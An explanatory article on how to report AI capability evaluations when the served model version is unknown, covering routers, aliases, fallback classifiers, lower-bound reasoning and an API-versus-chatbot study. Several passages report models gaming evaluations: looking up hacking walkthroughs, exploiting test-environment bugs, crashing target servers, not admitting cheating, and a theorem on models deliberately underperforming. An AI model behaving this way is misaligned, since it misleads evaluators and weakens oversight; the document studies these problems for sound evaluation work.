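# Reporting AI capability evaluations when the exact model version is uncertain

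## How an AI model is served, and what a tester can see of it

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as solve mathematics problems, find a flaw in a program or answer a medical question correctly. Most evaluations now test large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write answers to requests. Companies, government institutes, academics and journalists run these evaluations. They usually report the result in a sentence that names the model, such as "model X solved 60 of the 100 problems". That sentence is of little use to a reader who cannot tell what X was.

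Often nobody outside the company that serves an AI model knows exactly what produced a given answer. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) keep their strongest models on computers they control and answer requests over the internet, so a tester deals with a service in which the model is only one part. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the usual product as a model inside a wrapper of instructions, safety filters, search and other tools, and points out that one base model can support quite different systems depending on the wrapper. The *configuration* is everything in the service that shapes an answer, from the model to the serving software. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) says that providers assemble the configuration when each request arrives and change its layers on their own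 schedules, often without changing the public name.

Testers reach a model through an *access surface*. The consumer interface is the app or website that the public uses. The API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests and get back structured replies, which contain the text and some data about the request. For some models, anyone can also download the weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own machine. OpenAI's catalogue *Models* lists one example, gpt-oss-120b. A tester who runs a model this way also supplies everything around it, which removes most of the uncertainty about what is being tested.

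### One question, step by step

When a tester types a question into ChatGPT in early December 2026, the account's *access tier*, or plan, determines which models can answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and lowest-cost model of its family. Plus subscribers can choose medium or high "thinking" with newer GPT-6 models, and the two highest settings need a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. The tester can see the plan but has to look up what it includes, and OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* that the default model can change over time. Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as the default in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. A tester using the API instead requests a model by name.

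The request may then pass through a *router*, software that decides which model or setting handles it. Business users of ChatGPT have an option that lets the service add thinking automatically when the user has chosen the fast Instant setting. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the router can also change the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, which send traffic with signs of a cyberattack from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cyber tasks. An outside tester learns of such a change only if the provider shows a notice in the app or includes the answering model's name in the API reply. A model run from downloaded weights has no router unless the tester builds one.

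The service then assembles the text that the model will read. It starts with a system prompt, which contains the provider's instructions on tone, rules and available tools, and adds the conversation so far and any documents or search results. Consumers normally don't see the system prompt. API users write their own, and people who run downloaded weights control the whole text.

From that text, the weights produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. As Lin stresses, each answer is therefore a sample from a distribution, so the same system can get a question right once and wrong a minute later. The API now gives testers less control over this process than it used to. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, the setting for randomness, and returns no token probabilities, according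 to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026); Google (2026) deprecated its sampling settings in July. Those who hold the weights can still set the sampling and read the probabilities. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that later testers can use to check that they have exactly the same weights.

Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. ChatGPT has a slider for this, and the API has a parameter. Providers largely hide the reasoning itself. Anthropic gives API users a summary, and its *Refusals and fallback* lists a classifier that declines requests to reproduce the reasoning in the reply. A tester who runs downloaded weights can read all of the reasoning.

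While answering, the model may call tools such as web search, whose results are added to the text it reads. The provider chooses the tools in the app, and the tester usually chooses them in the API, though OpenAI also offers ready-made bundles. On 24 November 2026, it released "healthcare" configurations such as gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, which combine an existing model with software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources for web searches. A score from that configuration measures the whole bundle, and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own might do better or worse.

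Filters check the request and the answer. Anthropic describes its own in unusual detail for the Claude Fable models, its most capable general release, in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Classifiers examine every request, and when one flags offensive hacking, a large share of biology or certain work on building AI models, a less capable Opus model can answer instead. In the app, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the tester never typed can trigger them. On the API, a flagged request returns a refusal with a reason code unless the tester has set up a fallback model. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has an option to set a fallback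 model, so a benchmark run can mix two models by design.

The last stage is the displayed text, which can come from two models. If a classifier stops Fable partway through a streamed answer, Anthropic can have the fallback model, Opus, continue from the partial text. The stream's opening message will already have listed Fable as the model, so a tester who logs only that message will credit Fable with sentences that Opus wrote. For about an hour afterward, later turns in the same conversation may go straight to Opus without the marker that flagged the first switch, but each reply's "model" field and usage record still show which model answered.

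The provider decides how much of this a tester can see. In June 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, but no tester could have found it in a reply. The company estimated that the safeguard affected roughly 0.03% of traffic and, about a day after release, promised to make it visible. In an explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a robust one takes longer to build. A share of 0.03% is negligible for most tests, but the affected requests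 could have made up a large part of a test of AI research skill.

### Snapshots and aliases

A *snapshot* is one fixed release of a model. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. A snapshot's name can look just like an alias. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated release. But claude-sonnet-4-6 and the newer claude-opus-5 are snapshots, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. A reader has to know the provider's convention and the model's generation to tell whether a paper has named a snapshot or an alias.

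A tester wants a model's name to have what Ristea and Mavroudis call *referential stability*, meaning that it keeps referring to the same configuration across the times, places and users that a claim is meant to cover. A snapshot name fixes the weights, but much of the configuration can still vary.

### Five ways to lose track of the version

The interface may not name the model, or may name it imprecisely. ChatGPT's menu offers "Latest" with a thinking level beside it. "Latest" is GPT-6.2 for users who already have the newest picker and GPT-6 for those with the older one, and the menu does not mention that "GPT-6" is GPT-6 Sol. Two testers could both record "Latest, High" on the same afternoon and have tested different models. According to Google, the choices in the Gemini app as of April 2026 were Fast, Thinking and Pro. ChatGPT Voice can also hand harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra,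 as OpenAI (2026) announced in September.

The model behind an alias can change during a study. OpenAI's chat-latest is meant to let developers try the model that ChatGPT users get, and OpenAI changed the snapshot behind it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI's description of the alias also changed. In mid-2026 it pointed to the "Instant" model in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*; by August it pointed to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers, which free users do not get. A name with a version number can also start pointing to a different model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, but since 8 October it has automatically sent requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash, so a test script from September will still run but will test the newer model.

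A model's configuration can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It kept the same names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In May, OpenAI (2026) also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID never change, but this promise excludes the serving infrastructure. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change and produce minor differences in behaviour. An outside tester who notices a difference has no way to check which version of that infrastructure was running.

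Some services also divide requests among models. OpenAI says that subscribers to ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking, and that other users who reach a thinking limit "may continue with another available model". In the Gemini app, people who reach the limit for a stronger model can continue with Fast in the same chat. Since 17 May 2026, Google has calculated usage from the complexity of the prompt, the features in use and the length of the chat, so it is hard to predict which question of a long test will reach the limit. Gradual rollouts can also give users different models. In October, OpenAI (2026) told subscribers that some of them might see GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in the default presets of ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks.

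Finally, a tester may reach the model through a company other than its developer. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, offers a "GPT Chat Latest" that points to OpenAI's chat-latest, itself an alias, according to OpenRouter's *OpenAI* (2026). Cloud companies also host models themselves, and their copies can lag behind. When Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, the change reached its own apps and platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services "to follow", so for a time the same model name had different filters on different hosts. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a host may modify the model, quantise it (round its weights to save memory) or substitute another model, while claiming equivalence to the original.

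### Asking the model

A tester who is unsure which version a model is may ask it, but the reply is weak evidence. As Lin explains, a deployed model has fixed weights and produces each answer by sampling from probabilities that depend on the text it has just read. Nothing in that process looks up the label under which a company is serving the weights. The name in the reply may come from training text, much of which predates the model's name and some of which is about other chatbots. It may also come from later training, in which the company may have taught the model a family name with no version. If the system prompt contains a name, the reply will probably match it, but the tester then learns only what the provider or host typed there.

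Earlier text in a conversation can also lead a model to give the wrong name. If Fable had written its name before a classifier stopped it, the fallback model would continue from text containing that name, and would keep using the name if it stayed consistent.

The "model" field in an API reply is better evidence than the model's description of itself, because the serving software fills it in. The tester still has to trust the provider or host to report it accurately. Some fields are also less informative than they seem. In the marker that Anthropic adds when a fallback occurs, the entry for the requested model repeats the string the tester sent, while the entry for the model that took over gives its actual ID.

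Not knowing the exact version raises three questions. The first is what anyone can claim from answers that an unidentified version gave on a known date. The second is whether a result from a free or consumer account is only a *lower bound*, which shows that the system can do at least this much but leaves open how much more. Such an account may have reached a small model at a low reasoning setting, and researchers have measured gaps between consumer apps and APIs. The third is how far readers can rely on public tests to judge the models in use now, when the name in a published result may already refer to a different version.

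## What a success or a failure proves when the model is unidentified

Suppose a free chatbot app that shows no model name answers a hard geometry problem on 4 December 2026. The tester knows the date, the subscription plan and the answer, but not which weights or settings produced the answer. If the answer is right and nobody helped, this is good evidence that some AI system could solve that problem on that day. It is much weaker evidence that the app will solve a similar problem in January, because the provider may have changed the model by then.

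Ristea and Mavroudis give formal definitions that keep these conclusions apart. A *resolution* is a mapping from names to configurations:

$$r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of names, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of configurations, and $\bot$ means that a name resolves to no configuration. The resolution is stable for a name $i$ over a context $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same configuration for every observation $c$ in $C$. This is the formal definition of referential stability, and it depends on the context, since a name can be stable for one afternoon and unstable over a year. Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, has several kinds of names. A branch name moves to newer code by design. A tag should stay where it is, but someone can move it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it cannot later refer to different content.

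A claim about a named system is *bound*, in the sense of "tied", if the name refers to one configuration throughout the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise it is *unbound*. Any claim that a named system has some property contains two assertions. The substantive assertion is that some configuration had the property when someone tested it, and the referential assertion is that the name still refers to that configuration. An unbound claim may be true of the system that someone tested, but later readers have no way to find that system again.

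Not knowing the exact version matters most when a second team gets a different result. The original finding may have been wrong, the two teams may have used different methods, or the service may have changed. If the same model name can refer to different versions, nobody can tell which. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

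Stability requires the same configuration, but Ristea and Mavroudis count a failure only when the configurations are "materially different", and they do not say what makes a difference material. If any change counts, almost no claim about a hosted model is bound, since even OpenAI's own label for its backend kept changing under dated snapshot names. For capability tests, it seems more useful to count a change only if it could affect the property in the claim. New server software, for example, may alter the wording of an answer without affecting whether the model can do algebra. But an outsider often can't check what changed, so this looser reading depends on a good deal of guesswork.

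A tester who doesn't know the model can usually make only the substantive assertion. For a success, that is still worth a lot.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the standard argument that a success shows a system can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. Further training, better tools or a new way of prompting might let the same model succeed. One of the paper's examples is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of buffer overflows (flaws that let data spill past the memory reserved for it). Project Naptime then put GPT-4 Turbo in a new scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its steps. The model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date,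 but the example still supports the argument because the model did not change between the tests.

A success proves more than a failure because of what "can" means. According to Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, machine learning researchers mostly take "a model can do X" to mean roughly that the model reliably does X under some set of background conditions, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools. Finding one such set is enough to show the ability, but showing its absence would mean ruling out every set, and nobody can try them all. When a service doesn't identify its model, the model is unknown too. A success then shows that some model did the task in some conditions, while a failure shows only that one or a few unknown models failed in conditions that the tester mostly didn't choose.

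A model might also fail on purpose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of the asymmetry that covers this case. Mahran describes both the model and its evaluator by the inputs that each can tell apart. If a model can draw every distinction that its evaluator draws, and accurately represents how the evaluator perceives things, it can ignore its finer distinctions and answer exactly as a weaker model would, without its answers revealing this. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must treat them alike, so an evaluator who can tell them apart and tries both will detect the limitation. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model distinguishes, but they cannot establish a maximum unless the model cooperates.

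The theorem is about telling things apart, which is necessary for success at a task but not sufficient. A program that copies its input back passes Mahran's basic test without any understanding. If a free app scores poorly, a small model or a low reasoning setting is a more likely explanation than deliberate concealment.

Failures still prove something. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far someone's beliefs should move when testers try to get harmful output from a model and fail. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the true harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of nearly 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.3. A clean result is therefore much stronger evidence about common behaviour than about rare behaviour.

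How hard the tester tried also matters. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure elicits the behaviour from 90% of the models that pose the elevated risk and 10% of those that don't. A single failure of that procedure shifts the odds ninefold against the model posing the elevated risk. If a procedure succeeds equally often with both kinds of model, its failure doesn't change the odds.

Kaur's result may look like a rebuttal of Barnett and Thiergart, who say that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. 

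The two positions are compatible because they address different questions. A run of failures can put an upper limit on how often the tested service succeeds when people ask it in the same way, but not on what the model would do with a better method. Kaur makes the same distinction, arguing that a run of failures barely changes the odds that any method could get a model to produce an output, while a reproduced success with a 1% chance of being a false positive raises them a hundredfold.

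### How a success can mislead

A system can produce the right answer without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so Barnett and Thiergart overstate the case when they write that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the ability.

The model may have seen the answer before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using that benchmark, a widely used set of software engineering tasks, because it was increasingly contaminated. Testers often guard against this by using questions published after the model's training data ends. They don't know that date for an unidentified model, so only unpublished questions are safe.

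Models can also find answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched test logs from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found models looking up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online. Models succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark, Cybench. The share is small, but a model in a consumer app with web search could do the same with any published question, and the tester may have no full record of what it read.

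Luck is a problem mainly when correct answers are easy to guess. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, but hardly anyone would say it has abilities. On questions with four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70% on average. A long working program is very unlikely to appear by chance, so a single success is much stronger evidence of ability. The tester can also ask the same question many times. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's stable capability only if the chance of success is above a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. The right threshold depends on the purpose of the evaluation, since even an occasional success may matter if the ability is dangerous.

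People can also give the model the answer. In Harding and Sharadin's toy example, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. Real hints are less obvious. A tester who replies "check the second step" has told the model where its mistake is, and an app with memory may bring in a solution from an earlier chat.

Grading can also introduce very large errors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it got 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.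 METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model to do this. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. In one of the benchmarks Hamin and Edelman searched, at least 4.8% of logs contained a "success" in which the model crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. A tester who sees only final answers would miss most of this cheating.

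Finally, testers may pick the best of many runs. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to each question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. They wanted to estimate the accuracy of an ideal selector that always sends a question to the model most likely to get it right. Using the highest score any model achieved on each question overstates that accuracy, because it favours models that were lucky. If all 21 models had a true success rate of 50% on a question, the best of them would get about 79% of its ten answers right on average. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by modelling how the bias shrinks as the number of answers grows. They found that the uncorrected method had overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%.

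The same data show how much a single run of a single model can miss. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4% accuracy, and the ideal selector, after correction, averaged 88.8%. With ten tries from every model and a perfect judge to pick out a correct answer, the figure rose to 95.2%. The 82% of model performance that the paper's subtitle says benchmarks miss is actually the average reduction in errors. The perfect judge is also a big assumption, because a tester with an answer key can find the one correct attempt among ten, but a user who needs the answer usually can't. One success in ten attempts is a sound lower bound on what the service can produce but a poor guide to what a user will get by asking once.

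### What the result is a lower bound on

A genuine success on a free app is a lower bound on the capability of the service the tester used, on that date. People often want to apply it instead to the provider's best public model, its unreleased models, or AI in general.

Part of this step requires no assumption about which model answered. If the app solved the problem, then at least one of the provider's products could solve it that day, because the app is one of them. It follows that at least one AI system in the world could too. Both claims are about the best system in a group for that task, which is at least as good as the one the tester tried.

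A claim about a particular stronger model requires assuming that it does at least as well on the task. That assumption is usually reasonable for an average score but riskier for a single question. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that an older model answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 got the question wrong. The flips weren't limited to questions on which the old model had been unsure, so a tester can't assume that an upgraded model will repeat a confident success.

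Behaviour can also get worse in newer models. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 1.71 points higher than GPT-5 on restraint in giving advice, but still 0.65 points below the older GPT-4.1. Such comparisons need enough data, though. An earlier draft of the paper, using four shared scenarios, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.629 points lower than Opus 4.6 on the same measure. With 30 matched scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored higher.

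Scores can also depend on whether the model is accessed through an API or a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that the size and direction of the gap between the two varied with the system and the benchmark. Success on test questions also may not extend to practical work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a 60% score predicts performance on further questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set.

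A model's failure doesn't show that a stronger model would also fail. If a free app fails, a paid model may succeed, and the provider may have something stronger that the public cannot use. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol included a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and access to the model's raw reasoning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that even a provider's own tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, because other people may find better ways to use it. It recommends that providers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

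The biggest overgeneralization is to draw a *class-level claim*, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" as a whole, from one failed test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim applies to only one testing configuration if it omits how the tester elicited the ability. If the report also omits the model, readers can't tell which configuration that was. No number of failures by one unidentified model can support "AI cannot do this," although one well-checked success can support "An AI system did this."

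It will always be true that some system solved the problem on 4 December, but that doesn't show that the app can solve it now. The provider may have since moved free users to a smaller model or added a filter that blocks the question. After reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, regulators in several jurisdictions acted on what the system had already done. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem. The evidence of harm remained valid, but nobody outside xAI could use it to judge the version then in service.

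Failures go out of date even faster when models are improving. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Leaks or faulty grading could explain part of the rise, but a reader who took the early failures as a limit on AI coding would soon have been badly wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a free app doesn't identify its model and answers 140 of 200 questions correctly. Assume also that the tester drew the questions at random from a large pool, asked each in a new chat with memory off, and graded the answers properly. The score is 70%, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 63% to 76%. These figures estimate how the service would have done on the whole pool that day.

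What it implies about any one model depends on the router. If the router ignores the content of the question, the service's true rate $R$ is a weighted average:

$$R = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots$$

Each $w$ is the share of requests that one model handled, and each $p$ is that model's true success rate on the pool. An average can't be higher than its highest component, so at least one model behind the app has a true rate of $R$ or more, though the tester still doesn't know which. The best estimate of $R$ is 70%, but sampling error means it could be nearer 63%.

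Now suppose the provider discloses that a strong model handled at least 80% of requests. Even if the other models got everything wrong, the strong model's success rate could be at most 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%, before accounting for sampling error. Using the top of the Wilson interval instead of 70% raises this limit to about 95%. The limit exists only because the strong model's share of requests is larger than the service's score. If the strong model had handled 70% of requests or fewer, it could have answered all of them correctly and the service could still have scored 70%. Testers of consumer apps seldom know these shares, so they can seldom calculate a limit.

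The calculation changes if routing depends on the question. Suppose one model can answer only the algebra half of the pool and another only the geometry half. Each model alone would score 50%, but a service that always routes questions to the right model would score 100%. Likewise, a service may score 70% even if no single model in it would.

Some weaker limits still hold. With two models behind the app, at least one must have a true rate of at least half the service's, or 35% here. With $K$ models, the minimum is $R/K$. If a strong model handled 80% of the questions, its true rate can now be at most 90%, because it might have produced all of the service's correct answers (70%) and might also have answered the remaining 20% of questions correctly had it received them.

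Fowler and colleagues' results suggest that the two-halves case exaggerates a real effect. Their ideal selector beat the best single model on all 16 benchmarks, with gains from 0.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA to 15.9 on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations. Unlike that selector, real routers choose imperfectly, and providers also use them to save money, so a service may do worse than its best model.

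Routing can also depend on the question by accident. If the tester asks all the algebra questions first and the app switches to a smaller model at a usage limit, the smaller model receives most of the geometry questions. Asking the questions in random order prevents this, and recording the time of each answer may reveal a sudden drop in accuracy.

Now suppose the same app gets 0 of 20 on a set of harder questions. If its true success rate were $p$, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{20}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 14%, so the tester can say with one-sided 95% confidence that the app's success rate on such questions was below about 14%. This assumes independent trials. Asking one question 20 times would bound the success rate only on that question.

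The result is no evidence about a stronger model that the app didn't use, and only weak evidence about one that it used rarely. If the router sent a random 10% of requests to a strong model, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 questions reached it. Asking more questions would tighten the upper limit on the service's success rate, and by Kaur's calculation, 299 failures in a row would put that rate below 1%. But if free accounts never reach the strong model, those failures would be no evidence about what it can do.

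## Experiments comparing the API with the consumer chatbot

Published benchmark scores mostly come from the API, but most people use AI models through an app or website. A tester with only a consumer account needs to know how much the two differ. Since autumn 2025, several research teams have put the same questions to both and compared the answers.

The broadest test of ability is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, published in September 2026 by Jennifer Wang, Joachim Baumann, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University. They tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. All three companies have since released stronger models.

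The team used nine benchmarks and ran every question five times in the app and five times through the API, between 6 March and 24 May 2026. Software typed each prompt into the chat box in an ordinary browser. It waited until every session was ready, then submitted the prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to fall between the two. All accounts with the same company had the same plan and used the same network. The team turned off memory and chat history and used a new browser profile for each trial. It also turned off all tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so every Gemini prompt began with a request not to search, which the model could have ignored. The same software graded both sets of answers after stripping the app's formatting.

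On average, the seven systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the consumer chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven did better through the API, with differences ranging from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The table gives averages over the seven systems.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | API | App | Gap |
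|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 145 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 237 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 93 | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 96 | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 154 | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom a sentence refers to | 133 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
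| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 200 | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert-level facts | 200 | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| AITA | Siding with whoever asks | 100 pairs | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

The app was also less consistent. Two runs of the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the app.

The systems' rankings through the API only partly matched their rankings in the app. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores were between about 92% and 96% and a tiny change could reorder them. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Wang and colleagues also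 report a reversal on WinoGrande, where Sonnet led Haiku by 5.1 points through the API and trailed by 0.7 in the app. But 0.7 points on 133 questions is less than one question, so the app result is effectively a tie.

### What the averages hide

The AITA benchmark, which doesn't measure ability, raises the overall gap substantially. Its questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The model receives each dispute twice, once from each side, and loses the point if it says both times that the person asking was not in the wrong. Without AITA, the average gap in the published figures is 2.3 points and the median is 1.7, across the remaining 56 combinations of system and benchmark.

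The largest of those 56 gaps was on WinoGrande, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app. Repeated runs agreed 77.5% of the time in the app, compared with 95.9% through the API. Something unusual seems to have affected at least some of the app runs, and a typical user may not have encountered it.

With AITA included again, 42 of the 63 combinations showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The API did better in 40 of them. The app did better in the other two, both with GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored 91.3% in the app and 88.3% through the API on HellaSwag, and 93.9% and 91.5% on BBQ. The app also did better in five more combinations, but those differences were not statistically significant.

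The choice of benchmarks also limited how far the app could outscore the API, which got about 99% on ARC and GSM8K. The team wanted near-ceiling tests because they make a drop easy to see, but such tests would mostly miss any advantage the app had.

Wang and colleagues write that switching from the API to the app can lower scores as much as downgrading a full model version. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower on average in the app than through the API, while GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API. But the 5.0 is a signed average, in which gains and losses would cancel, and the 4.5 is an average of absolute differences, which ignores direction. When the version gap is also calculated as a signed average, GPT 5.4 Instant scored 1.3 points lower than GPT 5.3 Instant. It did worse on every benchmark except AITA, so downgrading would have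 raised the average score.

The comparison of gap sizes is valid. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored lower in the app than through the API on all nine benchmarks, so its average surface gap is 5.0 points whether the differences are signed or absolute. However, the surface gap was larger than the version gap on only four of the nine benchmarks, and WinoGrande alone accounts for about two-fifths of the total surface gap.

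### What might cause the gap

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the app and the API ran different models. The researchers paired each app with the closest API name they could find, but could not confirm that the weights were the same. For GPT 5.3 Instant, that name was an alias, gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Some of the gap could therefore be due to a difference in models rather than in how they were accessed.

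A second possible explanation for the gap is the app's hidden system prompt. The team added publicly circulated system prompts for five of the systems to the API requests. If those prompts explained the gap, the API's results should have moved to match the app's.

Adding the circulated prompts to the API lowered its repeat agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%. The accuracy gap between the API and the app barely changed, with the team reporting an average absolute gap of 6.5 points before the prompts were added and 6.4 after. The signed average gap shrank from about 3.4 points to about 0.5 because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On HellaSwag, for example, the added prompt reduced GPT 5.3 Instant's score from 88.3% to 63.0%, further from the app's 91.3%. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so these results don't rule out the app's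 real prompts as a cause of the gap.

Sampling settings had even less effect. The team varied temperature and top-p (which limits the choice to the most likely tokens) for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, and none of the eight sets of runs showed a significant change in accuracy. This is unsurprising for short questions with lettered answers, because a model that strongly favours option B will pick B at any ordinary setting. Repeated runs agreed 98.2% of the time. However, the team didn't vary these settings on WinoGrande or AITA, where the gaps were largest.

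The amount of reasoning is a more promising explanation. Changing the reasoning setting between low, medium and high made a significant difference in only one of eight sets of runs, by 2.2 points. Turning reasoning off had a much larger effect. Through the API, GPT 5.4 scored 94.0% on WinoGrande with reasoning and 85.4% without it, so an app that sometimes skipped reasoning would score lower. But this can't fully explain GPT 5.4 Thinking's 75.0% on WinoGrande in the app, which is well below the API score without reasoning.

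The team also looked for differences between accounts. Three Claude Sonnet accounts each scored about 84% on the 200 BBQ questions, but Sonnet scored 93.1% in the app in the main experiment. This nine-point difference is larger than all but six of the 63 gaps between app and API, and Wang and colleagues don't explain it. Haiku scored about 83% in the same check, so one guess is that the smaller model answered under Sonnet's name, and another is that someone mislabelled the data.

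The main text says that each question was asked in a new chat, but an appendix says that the BBQ questions followed one another in the same conversation. A rerun with fresh chats gave almost the same scores for the two systems tested, so the inconsistency probably matters little.

My reading of the evidence would be overconfident if it named one cause, and an outsider can't separate the remaining ones.

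All the accounts were also paid ones (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro), so the results don't cover free users.

### Conversation and advice

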